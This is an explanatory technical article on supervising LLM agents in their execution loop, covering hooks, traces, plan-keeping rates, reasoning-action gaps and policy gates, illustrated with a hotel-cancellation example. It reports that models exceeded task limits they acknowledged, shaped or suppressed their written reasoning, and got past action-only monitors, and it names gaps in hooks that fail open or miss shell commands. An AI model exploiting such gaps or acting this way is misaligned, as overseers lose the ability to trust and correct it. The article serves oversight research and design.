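# Monitoring LLM agents between planning and action: what a supervisor can observe in the execution loop

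## The agent's execution loop and the points where it can be observed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot by itself cancel a hotel booking, even if it can explain how. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, run a command, click a button on a web page or move money. The model only writes the request. A conventional program around it, the harness, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. This cycle, the execution loop, repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the harness ends the loop.

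The supervisor is whoever is responsible for the run and can stop or correct it, usually a person. One coding task can involve dozens of tool calls, so supervisors rely on monitors, which are programs or further models that read the record of the run and raise alerts. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) compares a record that people study after the run to an aircraft's black box, and a monitor to the cockpit alarm that sounds while the crew can still act.

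The loop goes back to ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions and uses each result to revise its plans. In planner-executor designs, one component writes a plan for the task and another carries it out. Designs differ in how strictly the executor must follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that declare no plan, agents that pass the plan to an ordinary ReAct loop as text, and agents in which the type of plan determines which code runs. When the plan is only passed as text, a supervisor can read it, but nothing in the software makes the agent follow it.

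In an invented example, a customer of a travel company has two hotel bookings, one in Lisbon and one in Porto. She asks the company to cancel the Porto booking and refund the $240 she paid for it. The company's agent has tools for listing bookings, cancelling them, issuing refunds and sending messages. It succeeds if the Porto booking is cancelled, the Lisbon booking remains, and the customer receives the $240 refund exactly once.

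### One turn of the loop

Suppose the agent has already looked up the two bookings. Its next turn goes like this:

1. Plan. The agent has a list of steps, or revises one: cancel Porto, refund the money, write to the customer.
2. Reasoning. The model writes a few lines about the immediate step, for instance that Porto is booking 7714 and that the cancellation should come before the refund.
3. Proposed tool call. The model names a tool and fills in its arguments: cancel booking 7714. Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
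4. Execution. The harness checks whether the agent has permission for the call and runs the tool.
5. Result. The tool returns a response, say "status: cancelled", and the harness adds it to the text that the model reads next.
6. Updated picture of the task. The agent now proceeds as if Porto were cancelled. No file holds this picture, and a supervisor can only infer it from what the agent writes and does afterwards.
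7. Decision. The model asks for another tool or stops.

In real runs, a model may issue a tool call without first writing a plan or any reasoning, or it may issue several calls at once.

The Agent SDK is a kit for building agents on the same loop as the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the loop ends when the model produces a response with no tool call. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, and the harness ends a run that reaches a cap with an error label such as "error_max_turns". A run that finishes by itself gets the label "success". These labels describe only how the loop ended, so if the agent cancelled Lisbon by mistake and then wrote a closing message, the harness would still label the run "success".

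### The trace and the world state

The time-ordered record of a run is its trace. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, give it a compact notation. Let g be the goal, o₀ what the agent observes at the start, and, for each step t, let rₜ be the recorded reasoning (if there is any), aₜ the action and oₜ the observation that comes back. After step t the trace is

τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

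and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the trace:

aₜ₊₁ ∼ π( · | g, τₜ)

Here π, the policy, stands for the model together with its settings and instructions. A monitor is a function that takes g and τₜ and returns an alert or a risk score. During the run, it has no access to later steps or to the final verdict. Some monitors use only part of the trace. Huang and colleagues, for example, define one that uses actions and observations and has no separate term for reasoning.

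In long runs the formula for the next action is only an idealisation, because a model can read a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation nears that limit, the Agent SDK replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A harness can archive the full transcript first, which gives a monitor a more complete history than the agent has.

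The world state is what is true in the systems the agent acts on, and none of the letters stands for it. An observation is a report about some part of that state, in whatever form the interface provides, such as a screenshot, the content of a page or a tool's response. "Status: cancelled" is an observation, while whether the hotel in Porto has released the room is a fact about the world state. The hotel may still be holding the room if, for example, the travel company's system has recorded the cancellation but has not yet passed it on. Neither the agent nor a monitor ever sees the whole world state.

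Some observations don't come from the environment. When the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal instead of the tool's result. Some harnesses also let a developer's code rewrite a genuine result before the model reads it. So oₜ is best understood as what the agent received at step t. A supervisor who wants to know what the tool returned has to check that the harness kept the original.

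### Where outside code can step in

A hook is a fixed point in the loop where outside code can record, change, pause or block what happens. LangChain's *Custom middleware*, a guide to hooks in the company's agent framework, describes hooks that run at a set point, which suit logging and validation, and hooks that wrap around each model or tool call. LangChain says a wrapper can also retry a call or fall back on another. Frameworks differ in how they name and implement hooks, but five positions cover most of what a supervisor needs.

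| Hook | What outside code can do there | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| After the plan | Record the plan, block it, pause for approval | Exists only where the agent declares a plan |
| Before a tool call | Record the call, change its arguments, block it, pause | Covers the calls it matches, not other routes to the same effect |
| After a tool call | Record the result, change what the model reads, block the next step | The tool has already run |
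| At a checkpoint | Record the saved state, pause, change the state on a new branch, roll back | Restores the harness's state or some files, not outside systems |
| At the stop | Record the final answer, change it, block the stop | Some runs end without reaching it |

Claude Code has a hook of the first kind in its plan mode, where the agent must present a plan and get the user's approval before it starts work. The agent presents the plan through an ordinary tool call, so a company's own code can receive the text and reject the plan. An agent that runs a flat ReAct loop has no such step, so supervision has to begin with its first action.

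The hook before a tool call gives the most control, because the model has specified the exact arguments but the tool has not yet run. In Claude Code, outside code can use this hook to allow the call, deny it, ask the user to decide, or defer it. Deferring ends the run with the call still pending, so that another program can resume the run later. The code can also rewrite the arguments. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides everything else.

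OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a case similar to the hotel one, an agent with a tool for cancelling customers' orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the harness records an interruption and returns a saved state instead of running the tool. Once someone approves or rejects the call, perhaps much later, the same run continues from that state.

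LangChain lets a human reviewer approve a tool call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond in the tool's place. The last option is meant for tools the agent uses to ask a person a question. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the harness passes the reviewer's message to the model as a successful tool result. If a reviewer used it to answer a proposed refund with "not yet, check the amount", the refund would be stopped, but the agent could reasonably treat it as completed. Heavy edits are also risky, because the model may reconsider its approach and call the tool again.

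This hook has two gaps that are easy to miss. First, developers usually attach it to tools by name, and an agent may have more than one way to do the same thing. In Anthropic's example, a hook stops the agent's file-editing tools from changing a file of secrets, but it doesn't run if the agent writes to the file with a shell command. Second, the hook itself can fail. In Claude Code, a checking script that crashes or times out does not block the call by default, and the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks. Developers can change a setting to block the call instead. For high-risk security work, OpenAI recommends the equivalent, which is to block any action that has not been reviewed.

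Outside code has less control after a tool call than before it. It can log the result, add a comment for the model or replace the output that the model reads, but Anthropic notes that any files written, commands executed or network requests sent have already taken effect. In the refund example, the after-call hook is the first chance to learn that something went wrong, but it runs too late to prevent it. Claude Code has another hook that runs after all the calls in a batch have finished and can halt the loop before the model runs again. The main after-call hook fires only when the tool finishes without an error. Errors trigger a separate hook, and a call that the harness rejects for malformed arguments triggers neither, so a monitor attached to one of these hooks gets an incomplete list of what the agent tried.

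Checkpoints are saved states from which a run can restart. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agents built as a graph of steps, saves one each time a round of steps finishes, and a person can inspect or change it. A change creates a new branch and leaves the old history intact. LangChain warns that restarting from a checkpoint reruns everything after it, including requests to outside services. If a supervisor restarted the hotel run from a point just before the refund, the agent might well issue a second refund, unless the payment system catches duplicates.

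Claude Code has a different kind of rollback, which restores files on disk. According to Anthropic, it does not undo most changes made through shell commands or edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), and it leaves the conversation unchanged, so the undone work remains in the agent's context. Neither kind of rollback affects the hotel or the bank. Undoing a wrong cancellation takes a new action, such as booking the room again, and the room may no longer be available.

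When an agent tries to finish, outside code can examine its final answer and block it from stopping. A stop hook in Claude Code might check that a refund exists and, if it doesn't, make the agent continue and tell it why. To prevent endless loops, the harness overrides the hook after eight consecutive refusals, and the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool. A related hook can keep an agent from marking an individual item on its task list as complete. The stop hook doesn't run when a user interrupts or the model's service returns an error, and hooks may not fire when a run hits its turn limit. A supervisor that checks only at this point can therefore miss some of the runs most likely to be incomplete.

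Every form of control over a run makes the agent wait. Code that runs in the background can log or send a notification, but by the time it produces a result, the agent has already continued to its next step.

### Three sources of evidence

A supervisor can use these hooks to get information from three sources. The first is the agent's words, including its plan, written reasoning, any stated confidence and closing message. The second is the harness's record, which lists the calls sent, their arguments, the responses received, the approvals and refusals, and how the loop ended. The third is the environment, which consists of the systems the agent acted on, here the booking database and the payment processor. Someone can query these systems without going through the agent.

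Suppose the agent ends with "Porto is cancelled and your $240 is on its way." If the record contains no refund call, the record alone is enough to show that the refund claim is false. But if the record contains a refund call that returned "ok", and the payment processor shows no refund, the record will agree with the agent's false claim. The record only copies what the tool returned, so someone has to check the payment processor to catch the error.

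The harness can make some of these queries itself. Claude Code has a hook that watches chosen files on disk and runs when they change, whether the change came from an editing tool, a shell command or a program unrelated to the agent. By contrast, the hook that runs after an editing tool reports only what that tool did. Each query to the environment covers only one part of its state at one moment, so a refund that is missing at noon may appear five minutes later.

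### How to score a monitor

Most monitors produce a risk score at each step and raise an alert when the score first reaches a threshold. To judge one, researchers run it on traces whose outcome they know and count. The measures that recur in this field are:

- Recall: the share of failed runs on which the monitor raises an alert.
- False-alarm rate: the share of successful runs on which it raises an alert.
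- Precision: the share of runs with an alert that did fail.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that the score ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show the recall and false-alarm rate at any particular one. Precision depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Suppose the travel company's agent handles 1,000 cancellations and gets 50 wrong, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the bad runs and 95 of the good ones, so about 30% of its alerts are correct. If the agent got 200 wrong, the same monitor would flag 160 bad runs and 80 good ones, and its precision would be 67%.

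These measures don't capture calibration, which is whether a stated risk of 20% comes true one time in five. They also don't account for timing, so an alert raised after the money has gone to the wrong customer adds as much to recall as one raised before the call. This is a reason to also measure lead, which is how early in the run the first alert arrives, as Huang and colleagues do.

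## Logged plans and written reasoning

A logged plan lets a supervisor read what an agent is about to attempt before it has changed anything. The simplest plans are ordered lists of subgoals, like the hotel agent's. Some plans also contain preconditions, facts that must hold before a step makes sense, such as that the customer paid the $240 for Porto alone and not for both rooms. Preconditions are useful because someone can check each one before the agent reaches the step that depends on it.

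Plans also differ in how much freedom they leave the agent. Oota and colleagues had models choose among four kinds of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps that the agent follows to the end. With a sequential plan, the agent takes one step at a time and may rewrite the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller steps. In a search plan, the agent drafts several plans and tries each, and a judge model picks the best attempt.

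### Checking a run against its plan

Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that checks whether agents follow their declared plans by comparing each plan with the trace. The program first discards any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action. For each remaining step, it searches the trace for an action with the same purpose and target. The matches must appear in the declared order, but any number of other actions may come between them. A run passes only if every step the program can score has a match.

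One of their example plans has six steps: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, put the mug in. The agent found no mug on the first countertop, went to a second and then carried on as planned. The extra visit doesn't count as a failure under this rule. If the agent had gone straight to the coffee machine with a dirty mug, it would have failed.

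The researchers ran the test on three open-weight models and four benchmarks, with three repetitions each. ALFWorld has household chores in a simulator, Mind2Web and WebArena have tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has real bugs in software projects. In every run in the table below, the harness passed the plan as text to an ordinary ReAct loop but did not enforce it.

| Runs that kept the declared structure | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
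|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134 tasks) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (204 tasks) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

Oota and colleagues call the mismatch between an agent's declared plan and its execution the plan declaration-execution gap. The 22–45% range in their abstract leaves out WebArena and Gemma-4's 12% on SWE-bench Verified. The gap is widest for hierarchical plans. On ALFWorld, the three models kept the structure of such plans in 11%, 5% and 1% of runs, though the 11% figure is based on only a handful of plans.

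Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Mind2Web shows a similar decline, and even on WebArena, DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 69% for plans with four or five steps to 45% for plans with eight to ten.

Some of the drop on longer plans is expected, because a single missed step fails the whole run. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it would complete about 37% of plans with four or five steps and 24% of plans with six or seven. DeepSeek-V4's figures on ALFWorld are 37% and 21%, so for that model longer plans may fail mainly because they contain more steps to miss. For Gemma-4, which completes 50% of the shorter plans, the same calculation predicts about 36% on the longer ones. The measured figure is 5%, so the number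 of steps can't be the whole explanation. Longer plans are probably also used for harder tasks.

The test is better suited to comparing large groups of runs than to raising an alert on a single run. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The program's kappa with each of them was 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues take this as support for the program, since its agreement with people is about as high as people's agreement with each other. But the low agreement also means that it is often unclear whether an agent followed its plan, even to someone who has the plan and the whole trace.

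### Enforcing the plan

Oota and colleagues propose instead letting the kind of plan the model declares determine which code the harness runs. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's success rate with this approach was 0.92, compared with 0.48 when the harness only passed the plan as text. On SWE-bench Verified, it was 0.44, compared with 0.36.

Those two headline figures come from applying the single best kind of plan to every task in a benchmark, regardless of which kind the model had declared. The best kind was search on ALFWorld and hierarchical on SWE-bench Verified. When the harness enforced the kind the model had declared, success was 0.72 on ALFWorld and 0.415 on SWE-bench Verified. Both results still improve on passing the plan as text, but the gain on ALFWorld is only a little over half the headline gain. On WebArena, enforcing DeepSeek-V4's own choice gave 0.46, slightly below the 0.47 it reached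 with the plan as text.

Search also has the advantage of trying up to four plans, each from a freshly reset environment. Many real agents can't do this, because nobody can reset a bank or a hotel's booking system between attempts. Extra attempts alone don't explain search's result, since three ordinary ReAct runs with the same judge choosing among them reached only 0.53 on ALFWorld. The most literal form of enforcement, a fixed list that the agent must follow without revision, scored 0.56 on ALFWorld, not far above the 0.48 for the unenforced plan.

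The SWE-bench Verified results don't show that an agent is more likely to succeed when it completes more of its plan. Under enforced hierarchical planning, DeepSeek-V4 declared nearly 14 small steps per task and completed about two of them within its budget, in the one repetition for which the researchers report the count. This kind of plan had the highest success rate. A progress bar based on it would have shown a supervisor around 16% completion at the end of runs that fixed the bug.

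A good-looking plan doesn't predict much either. Oota and colleagues had a judge model score ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 on whether they were complete, feasible and well ordered, without showing it what happened next. The correlation between that score and success never exceeded 0.18. So a person who approves a plan at the first hook because it reads well has learned little about whether the run will succeed. Approval may still be worthwhile as a way to catch a misunderstood goal or a step the agent should never take.

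### Drift and sensible replanning

Suppose the hotel agent cancels the Porto booking and the response shows that the booking system has already refunded the $240. The agent should now skip the refund step, but a strict order check would fail this run and pass one in which the agent refunded the customer twice. The check only detects whether the agent departed from the plan, not whether it should have.

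The best evidence on this comes from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, who examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. Here the plan came from the developers' instructions and not from the agent. It had four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers split compliance into three parts:

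- Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run at all.
- Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances come in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds work of another kind.

The overall score is the geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). In one example from the paper, navigation first appears at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. Three of the four phases are in sequence, so the order score is 3/4. With full coverage and no unplanned phases, the overall score is about 0.91, even though the agent did not fix the bug.

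Phases are much easier to recognise than the free-form steps in the ALFWorld plans. When two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by phase, their agreement with each other and with the automatic labels reached a kappa of 0.99. A supervisor who wants to check reliably whether an agent follows its plan should therefore probably ask for one with a few broad phases, although this check will miss errors inside a phase.

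Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan significantly more often in runs where they fixed the bug. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was negligible. GPT-5 mini complied less often in runs where it fixed the bug, though the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the model skipping the reproduction phase on easy bugs, where the description contained enough information to find the fault, and following the plan more closely on hard ones.

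Sometimes the plan caused the failure. Of the 497 bugs, each model had between 4 and 16 that it consistently fixed only when the researchers removed the plan. In those cases the plan had told the model to write a test that reproduced the bug, and the model wrote a faulty test and got stuck trying to satisfy it. Liu and colleagues caution that the models may have seen some of these solutions in training. Across all the bugs, removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, and repeating the plan every five steps raised it. This fits their suggestion that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages accumulate after it. Departures from a plan are therefore a bad sign on average, but any particular one may be an improvement.

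One remedy is to score the run against the latest version of the plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a judge model that finds the initial plan in the trace, looks for later replanning, and gives full marks if the agent followed the revised plan exactly. Oota and colleagues give a similar instruction to the judge they use for plan completion. This only works if the agent writes its revisions down, and an agent could get full marks by rewriting its plan after every departure. The harness should therefore keep every version, together with the result that came just before each change, so that a supervisor can check whether the result justified the change. For example, a result showing that the system has already refunded the customer is a reason to drop the refund step. If a step disappears without any new information, the agent has more likely drifted.

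An agent can also follow its plan while misreading the situation. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of models on grid puzzles, with one model setting subgoals and the other choosing moves. Both models reported their beliefs about the puzzle, such as where each object was, in a fixed format, and a program compared the reports. The models contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed runs, while the acting model departed from a subgoal in only 31%. Even among runs where the acting model followed every subgoal, 83% contained a contradiction.

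Long runs offer many chances for at least one contradiction, so the 85% alone doesn't establish a cause. The researchers' experiments are more persuasive. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol in the acting role returned it for replanning in 0.4% of cases. That rose to 94.5% when the model was given the relevant facts about the grid, while random facts in the same format made no difference. This suggests that a supervisor should log the facts behind each step as well as the step itself. The comparison is easy to run because it doesn't require access to the true state of the grid, but it will miss a mistake that both models share.

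### When the reasoning and the action disagree

A plan covers the whole task, while written reasoning (which researchers often call the chain of thought) covers the next step. A supervisor who reads the reasoning is assuming that the agent's next action will match it.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured how often it does, using agents that operate phones from screenshots. Their datasets record the correct action for each step. That let the researchers score the agent's action and, separately, the action that its reasoning pointed to. To get the second score, they gave another model the reasoning, the screenshot and any history, and had it predict the action that should follow. Two kinds of mismatch come out of this:

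- The execution gap is the share of steps on which the reasoning points to the correct action and the agent takes a wrong one.
- The reasoning gap is the share of steps on which the agent takes the correct action and the reasoning points to a different one.

The hotel agent would show an execution gap if it reasoned that Porto is booking 7714 but then cancelled 7741. Anyone who approved the call based on that reasoning would have approved the wrong cancellation. The agent would show a reasoning gap if it argued for cancelling Lisbon but then correctly cancelled Porto. A careful reader of that reasoning would have stopped the call.

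Across six agents and three datasets, the execution gap ranged from 2.3% to 21.8% of steps and the reasoning gap from 2.1% to 10.6%. The execution gap was larger in 14 of the 18 combinations. It was especially large for agents working with Chinese apps unlike those in their training data, where they often described the right button but then missed it. In a separate comparison of three sizes of one agent family, both gaps shrank as the models grew, but the largest model still had an execution gap above 10%.

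These rates are rough. The model that interprets the reasoning agreed with human judges on 77–94% of steps, so its errors are about as common as the gaps it measures. The human labels also exclude every step on which the two annotators disagreed, and those were presumably the hard ones. Because the interpreting model sees the screenshot, it may sometimes infer the correct action from it when the reasoning is vague, which would inflate the execution gap. Some mismatches are harmless. In the paper's example of a reasoning gap, the agent wrote that it would tap the back arrow on the screen and then pressed the phone's back key. The agents were open models from 2025, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current frontier models.

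Nobody has the list of correct actions during a live run, so a monitor can only compare the reasoning with the proposed call and flag disagreements. Dong and colleagues' results suggest roughly how many wrong actions this would catch. The reasoning pointed to the correct action in 15% to 56% of the steps where the agent acted wrongly, depending on the agent and dataset. In the remaining steps the reasoning was also wrong, and the monitor would not flag a wrong action that followed from it.

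Another problem with relying on what an agent wrote earlier is that the harness may log reasoning the agent no longer has. In Oota and colleagues' experiments, the harness by default did not pass earlier reasoning back to the model. One of the phone agents saw no history, and another saw at most the last four steps. If the hotel agent writes at step 3 that it must leave Lisbon alone, the supervisor can still read this at step 9, but the agent may be working without it.

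### How much of the reasoning appears in writing

All of this assumes that there is reasoning to read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning is part of that evidence, and AISI warned in May 2026 that it might become less useful as models improved. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests of frontier models, that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

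AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without any written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

One reason to trust written reasoning is that a model must write down some of its thinking when a task takes more thought than it can manage silently. The more it can manage silently, the fewer tasks this argument covers. Deciding which of two bookings to cancel takes far less thought than 40 minutes of competition mathematics, so a model that can do that much mathematics silently could make the decision without writing anything. A long investigation with many dependent steps may still force it to write, although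 mathematics problems are an imperfect guide to how much silent planning a model can do in an agent's loop.

Models have also quickly become better at controlling what they do write. Shivam describes an earlier study led by OpenAI in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Researchers told 13 models to change their reasoning in specified ways, such as avoiding certain words, and the models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI later reported, in its own safety report on GPT-6 Astra, that on reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The Financial Express summarises that report in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In OpenAI's tests, some of Astra's runs contained tool calls but no written reasoning.

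Longer reasoning still gives a monitor some protection. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models struggle to keep specified content out of their reasoning when it runs to tens of thousands of words. When an agent writes only a few lines before each call, its reasoning is closer to the short reasoning on which Astra scored 60.9%.

All of these tests measure what models can do when told to. AISI has no figures on how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use, and OpenAI denies that Astra routinely deceives users. OpenAI reports that Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if those flags depend even partly on readable reasoning, a model that writes less of it would produce fewer flags for that reason alone.

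A supervisor also needs to know which text the log contains. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can record every token it generates. A company that offers its model only as an online service can choose to return the raw reasoning, a summary, or nothing. A summary may be enough to follow the general direction of a run, but it is a poor basis for comparing reasoning with actions. It tends to omit details such as a slip of 7741 for 7714, and a mismatch might come from the summary rather than the agent.

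### Reading reasoning without relying on it

In July 2025, 41 researchers from the major US AI companies and security research institutions made the best-known case for reading models' reasoning. As Galetti (2026) recounts in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, they described it as a valuable safeguard that arose by accident and that changes in model design could remove. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

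Written reasoning is useful to a monitor mainly because it comes before the call and can reveal intent that the actions leave unclear. The monitor can respond to it while the harness can still block the action. When AISI tested Astra in simulated security exercises, the model often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them, according to the Financial Express. An investigator who saw only the actions could not have told this apart from a misunderstanding. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, although in this case clearer instructions about what was off limits also greatly reduced the behaviour.

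In AISI's simulated tests, recent models got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier ones, so watching only actions is not a safe alternative to monitoring reasoning. But reasoning is hardest to check in the cases where it is most needed. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. If the actions look normal, nothing else in the trace contradicts a harmless explanation.

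Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a call is wrong than that it is right. A line such as "the customer asked for Porto but I will cancel both" is a good reason to pause the call, even though some such alarms will be false. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the call is right, and it gets weaker as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so the harness still has to check that the booking number in the proposed call belongs to Porto.

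## Checks on a proposed action before it runs

The hook that runs before a tool call is the place to check that booking 7714 is the one in Porto, which takes a single database lookup. Code at this hook receives the tool's name, its arguments and anything the harness tracks about the run, such as the current step of a declared plan. It can also query the booking system, but it can't observe the effects of the call, which hasn't run yet.

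A supervisor can tell almost everything about the effect of a tool that cancels one booking from its arguments, but may learn very little about a shell command's effect from the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which runs instructions stored in a separate project file. In one project those instructions delete only the build folder, and in another they delete the source code and its entire history. A supervisor that checks only the command can't tell these cases apart, because the command is the same in both.

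A harness can run several checks at this hook, starting with those that take the fewest resources, so that the more demanding ones run only on calls that need them. A format check confirms that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. A rule, or precondition, compares the call with the current state of a database or a plan. A risk classifier is another model that judges whether the call is dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for. Human review takes the most resources, so it comes last.

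Format checks take very little compute, but they may catch nothing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added a format check to a function-calling benchmark with 200 entries, and it never fired. The model's typical errors there were valid calls made in the wrong order or at the wrong point in the task.

### Rules for tools that accept forbidden calls

Many tools check little beyond the form of a call. An airline's cancellation tool may confirm that a reservation exists, mark it as cancelled and return a success message, even if the fare rules forbid the cancellation. Those rules appear only in a policy document that the model is told to follow. Reddy and colleagues call such tools policy-permissive. They studied such tools in the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves simulated customers and a program checks the final state of the database. In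 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

Their remedy is a gate, a short piece of ordinary code with this form:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

A gate doesn't use a model or change anything, and it always returns the same result for the same input. If it rejects a call, the agent's model receives the reason. In the hotel example, a gate on refunds could require that the booking's status is "cancelled", that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that no earlier refund exists for the same booking.

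Four gates raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs (50 tasks, five runs each). The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 21 percentage points. A repetition with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

The researchers then compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted the block as correct if that solution did not make the call either. They included a fifth gate outside the main set.

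| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation allowed by fare rules | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage charged correctly | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Number of passengers unchanged | 9 | 9 | +4 points |
| Basic economy rules (fifth gate) | 18 | 15 | +6 points |

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. The last column doesn't fit that claim very well, since removing the gate lowered the score by only 2 points. Differences this small could be chance. It is safer to conclude that the gates together helped and that the baggage gate, which was wrong 40 times out of 42, needed fixing before anyone relied on it.

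Gates are particularly useful when a customer misleads the agent. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate looks up the facts in the database, so the customer's claims don't affect it. But a gate can't make the agent recover from a rejection. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

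The evidence comes from one domain, and the researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they used to write them. They didn't check whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well. Gates also improved a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain goes as low as 0.4 points and nobody has repeated the test. Gates didn't help in a retail domain where the tools already refuse forbidden calls, so a company that controls its own tools can put the rule inside the tool and skip the gate.

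### Enforcing a verified plan

A gate checks one call at a time. It can block a cancellation, but it can't require the agent to do something later, such as reading a file back after writing it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan that a program verifies before the agent calls any tool.

Setting up the system, Soteria, means translating the policy document into logical formulas. A language model drafts them and people correct them, which took a few hours per benchmark. One airline rule is that an agent must confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of a trip before cancelling it. As a formula:

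∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

Every cancellation must come after a check that confirmed no flight on the same reservation had been flown.

The agent then writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a diagram of states joined by arrows. An arrow can stand for a tool call and can carry a guard, which is a condition on earlier results that must hold before the agent may follow the arrow. An automated verifier checks that every call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In the paper's example, a first draft looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if there are 24 or fewer. The verifier rejects this draft because no path includes the flown-flight check. The planner gets the error and can try again, up to eight times in the experiments.

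A correct plan doesn't stop the agent from skipping a step during the run, as the low plan-keeping rates that Oota and colleagues measured make clear. In Soteria's strict mode, the harness therefore compares each proposed call with the arrows leading out of the current state. The paper traces a run in which the agent tries to cancel too early:

| State in the plan | Agent's proposed call | What the harness does |
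|---|---|---|
| Look up reservation | Get reservation RES123 | Runs it and stores the record |
| Check flown status | Cancel RES123 | Blocks it and lists the calls available here |
| Check flown status | Check that no flight has been flown | Runs it; the result is true |
| Check age | Calculate hours since booking | Runs it; the result is 12 |
| Apply rule | None | Takes the "24 hours or less" branch |
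| Cancel | Cancel RES123 | Runs it; the reservation is cancelled |
| Done | Any further call | Drops it |

The harness first stages each permitted call by matching it to an arrow whose guard is true, then runs it on the next step. The delay leaves time to inspect the final arguments. If the tool fails, for example because of a network timeout, the plan does not advance and the agent can retry. If the tool runs but its result violates the tool's stated postcondition, the harness stops the whole run, because the verification holds only if the tool behaves as described.

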